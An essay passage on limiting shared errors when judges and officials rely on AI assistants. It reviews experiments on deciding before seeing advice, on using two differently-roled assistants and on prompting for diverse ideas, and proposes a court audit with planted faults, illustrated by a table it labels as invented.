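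In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice about changing the ingredients of a meal. Participants had to decide first, wait for the advice or request it. Overall, people followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they immediately saw the advice and an explanation. They also tended to dislike the designs that worked best, which makes busy staff less likely to keep using them voluntarily.

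Deciding first is meant to weaken the model's influence on the user, and even a moderate change could greatly reduce shared errors. Suppose two people use one model that always gives the same answer, and each adopts its judgment in half the cases. By the earlier formula, *c* = *a*²*r*, the correlation between their errors is 0.25. If deciding first reduces adoption to 30 per cent, the correlation falls to 0.09. However, they also reject more of the model's correct advice. That makes deciding first a poor choice for a technical calculation, but it may be a good one for an appeal, where a judge is useful mainly because she might disagree.

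In both experiments, people had all the information they needed before they decided. Deciding first offers less protection to a judge who starts from a model's summary, as with the timelines that Rodriguez reads before hearings. Reading the whole file first would solve this but remove most of the time saving. The X-ray experiment can't show how much time this would add, because reading a long file takes far longer than looking at an image.

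Some courts are trying the opposite order. According to Bug's *Učinkovitost algoritama u pravosuđu pravno i moralno upitna*, Taiwan has tested a tool for drink-driving and fraud cases that drafts a complete judgment, including the facts, reasons and conclusion, for the judge to edit. A court in Frankfurt has tested a tool that prepares drafts in disputes over air passengers' rights. Greater speed and consistency may justify this for repetitive claims with fixed rules. It is harder to justify in a fraud case that depends on what the defendant knew, because the judge reads the draft's version of the facts before forming her own.

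### Two assistants with different roles

Another approach is to change the assistance itself. The writing experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* compared people who wrote alone with people who had one assistant or two. Each participant wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one. The single assistant was either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and it gave brief feedback as the essay developed. Participants with two assistants had both models, which the researchers randomly assigned to different roles. For the argumentative essay, one model focused on counterarguments and persuasion, and the other on logic and evidence. For the creative essay, one focused on imagination and voice, and the other on structure and craft.

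The researchers recruited 419 people online, but only 247 passed the attention check and wrote two usable essays. GPT-5.2 scored the essays, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters. To measure diversity, they compared the essays' key points, as Padmakumar and He had done, but used embeddings.

| How people wrote | Change in quality (1–5 scale) | Similarity of key points |
|---|---|---|
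| Alone | — | 0.735 |
| With one assistant | +0.33 | 0.748 |
| With two specialized assistants | +0.23 | 0.737 |

The results suggest that two assistants can improve essays without making their ideas more alike, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The difference between one assistant and two was not significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.065). The difference between one assistant and none was significant (*p* = 0.033), but would not have been if the researchers had corrected for making three comparisons, as they did for quality. The effect of a single assistant was also small.

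The pair in the experiment also differed from the single assistant in both the number of models and their roles, so two copies of one model with different roles might have worked as well. This matters to institutions because giving one tool two roles is much easier than buying from two suppliers. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, using models from different companies made little difference to how often they erred together. Assigning different roles would instead influence a model's lean by directing it to different considerations.

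Participants with two assistants were more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused. One participant found the suggestions distracting and became less sure of the essay's direction. An official with 20 files to finish might respond by ignoring one assistant, which would undo the benefit. But participants with two assistants were more confident about writing alone in future than those with one.

The paper's other experiment used mathematics problems, which have right answers. Some of its 315 participants had an AI tutor, some had two AI "peers" that made typical mistakes, and some had both. In a later test without AI, the group given both answered about 65 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 59 per cent for the group given only the tutor and 42 per cent for the group given no help. The difference between 65 and 59 per cent could easily be due to chance, so the results don't establish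 that seeing plausible mistakes helps people catch them. The idea would still be worth testing with judges, who have to recognize bad arguments.

Neither experiment tested omissions. An assistant that looks for counterarguments in a draft refusal may miss the hospital letter if the draft doesn't mention it. To catch omissions, an assistant would have to read the whole file and search for facts that contradict the draft.

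### Asking one model for varied answers

A user can also ask a single model for variety. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch had GPT-4 propose new products for college students, using many different prompts. Its ideas were usually less varied than those of a group of students. The most effective prompt told it to list short ideas, revise them to be bolder and more different, and only then describe each one. The resulting ideas were nearly as varied as the students'.

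Giving each person a wider list of options addresses the model's lean toward certain answers, but it doesn't necessarily make different people's lists differ. If a model gives every official the same ten possible grounds for a decision, they may all pick the first two. In Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, offering writers five ideas instead of one did little to preserve variety. A longer list also takes longer to read, and unusual answers in law are often unusual because they are wrong.

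An institution could vary people's starting points by giving their assistants different personas, or roles for the model to play. One official's assistant might examine a refusal as a claimant's adviser and another's as a hospital doctor. The doctor persona would be more likely to ask where the claimant was on the day of the assessment. But then a claimant's chances could depend on which persona her official received, which is the arbitrary variation that agencies try to eliminate. Using the personas at different stages would be fairer, because every file would go through the same set of questions, but the official and the reviewer would start from different ones.

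### An audit of assisted and unassisted decisions

To find out whether any of these measures work, an institution has to compare decisions by different people on the same case. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend such comparisons to measure how much professionals disagree. In a convergence audit, the institution would also add known faults to the files to distinguish shared mistakes from shared good judgment.

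A court could start with an audit of 80 closed, anonymized files. In 40, experts would plant or identify a decisive fact that is easy to overlook. The other 40 would contain no such fact, so that the judges didn't expect one every time. Six judges would decide each file without consulting one another, three with the court's assistant and three without it, and would state their main reasons as well as their conclusions. If each judge took ten files, half with the assistant, the audit would need 48 judges, about a quarter of Quebec's Superior Court.

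The table shows invented results for the 40 files with a fault.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed by individual judges | 36 of 120 (30%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Files that all three would miss if errors were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |
| Files that all three missed | 2 | 4 |

In this example, the assistant makes individual judges more accurate but doubles the number of faults that nobody catches. An ordinary evaluation would show only the improvement. Both groups had the same files, so the difficulty of the files can't explain the contrast. The numbers are small enough that it could be due to chance, and the court would need to repeat the audit with new files or pool its results with other courts before drawing a firm conclusion.

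The records of what each judge asked and received would help identify the cause. If the summaries left out the decisive fact, the problem is the model's lean, and the court should change the tool or its instructions. If the summaries included the fact but the judges overlooked it, the problem is the effect on the user. The court could then require judges to decide before consulting the tool, or improve their training, since training changed how Pakistani judges used JudgeGPT.

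To measure how often institutions miss the same faults, the court would then pass the decisions that missed a fault to appeal judges, and an agency could do the same with an inspectorate. Some reviewers would use the same assistant as the first judge, some a different one and some none. If reviewers with the same assistant found fewer of the faults than the others, the institutions would have a reason to use different tools, or to require reviewers to read the original file first.

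To see how people behave under the pressure of real work, which an audit with closed files can't show, a court could introduce its assistant in stages. Quebec's Superior Court did this by giving some judges access later than others. Researchers who didn't know which judges had access could then compare how many different grounds the judges used in similar cases. The Superior Court had also planned a control group, but dropped it because supporting the participants took too much work. Its judges met every week to share ways of using the tools. Such meetings would complicate a convergence audit, because they could make the judges' methods more alike even if the model's answers did not.

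Between audits, staff could run a simpler check by asking the assistant to summarize the same 40 files and counting the decisive facts it omits. They should repeat this whenever the supplier changes the model. The Superior Court had to delay its Copilot trial by several weeks because an update to the underlying model changed how its assistants behaved. Staff could also test other suppliers' models on the files to see whether they omit the same facts. This matters because institutions may choose the same supplier without coordinating. Norway's court administration, Domstoladministrasjonen, has also tested Microsoft Copilot.

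The court should control the audit, because the records could reveal how judges deliberate. Quebec's Superior Court took similar care to keep the justice ministry from influencing its assistants. But a court could safely publish the kinds of facts that its AI assistant most often omits. A claimant's lawyer who knew that it tends to omit hospital letters could put one on the first page of the appeal.
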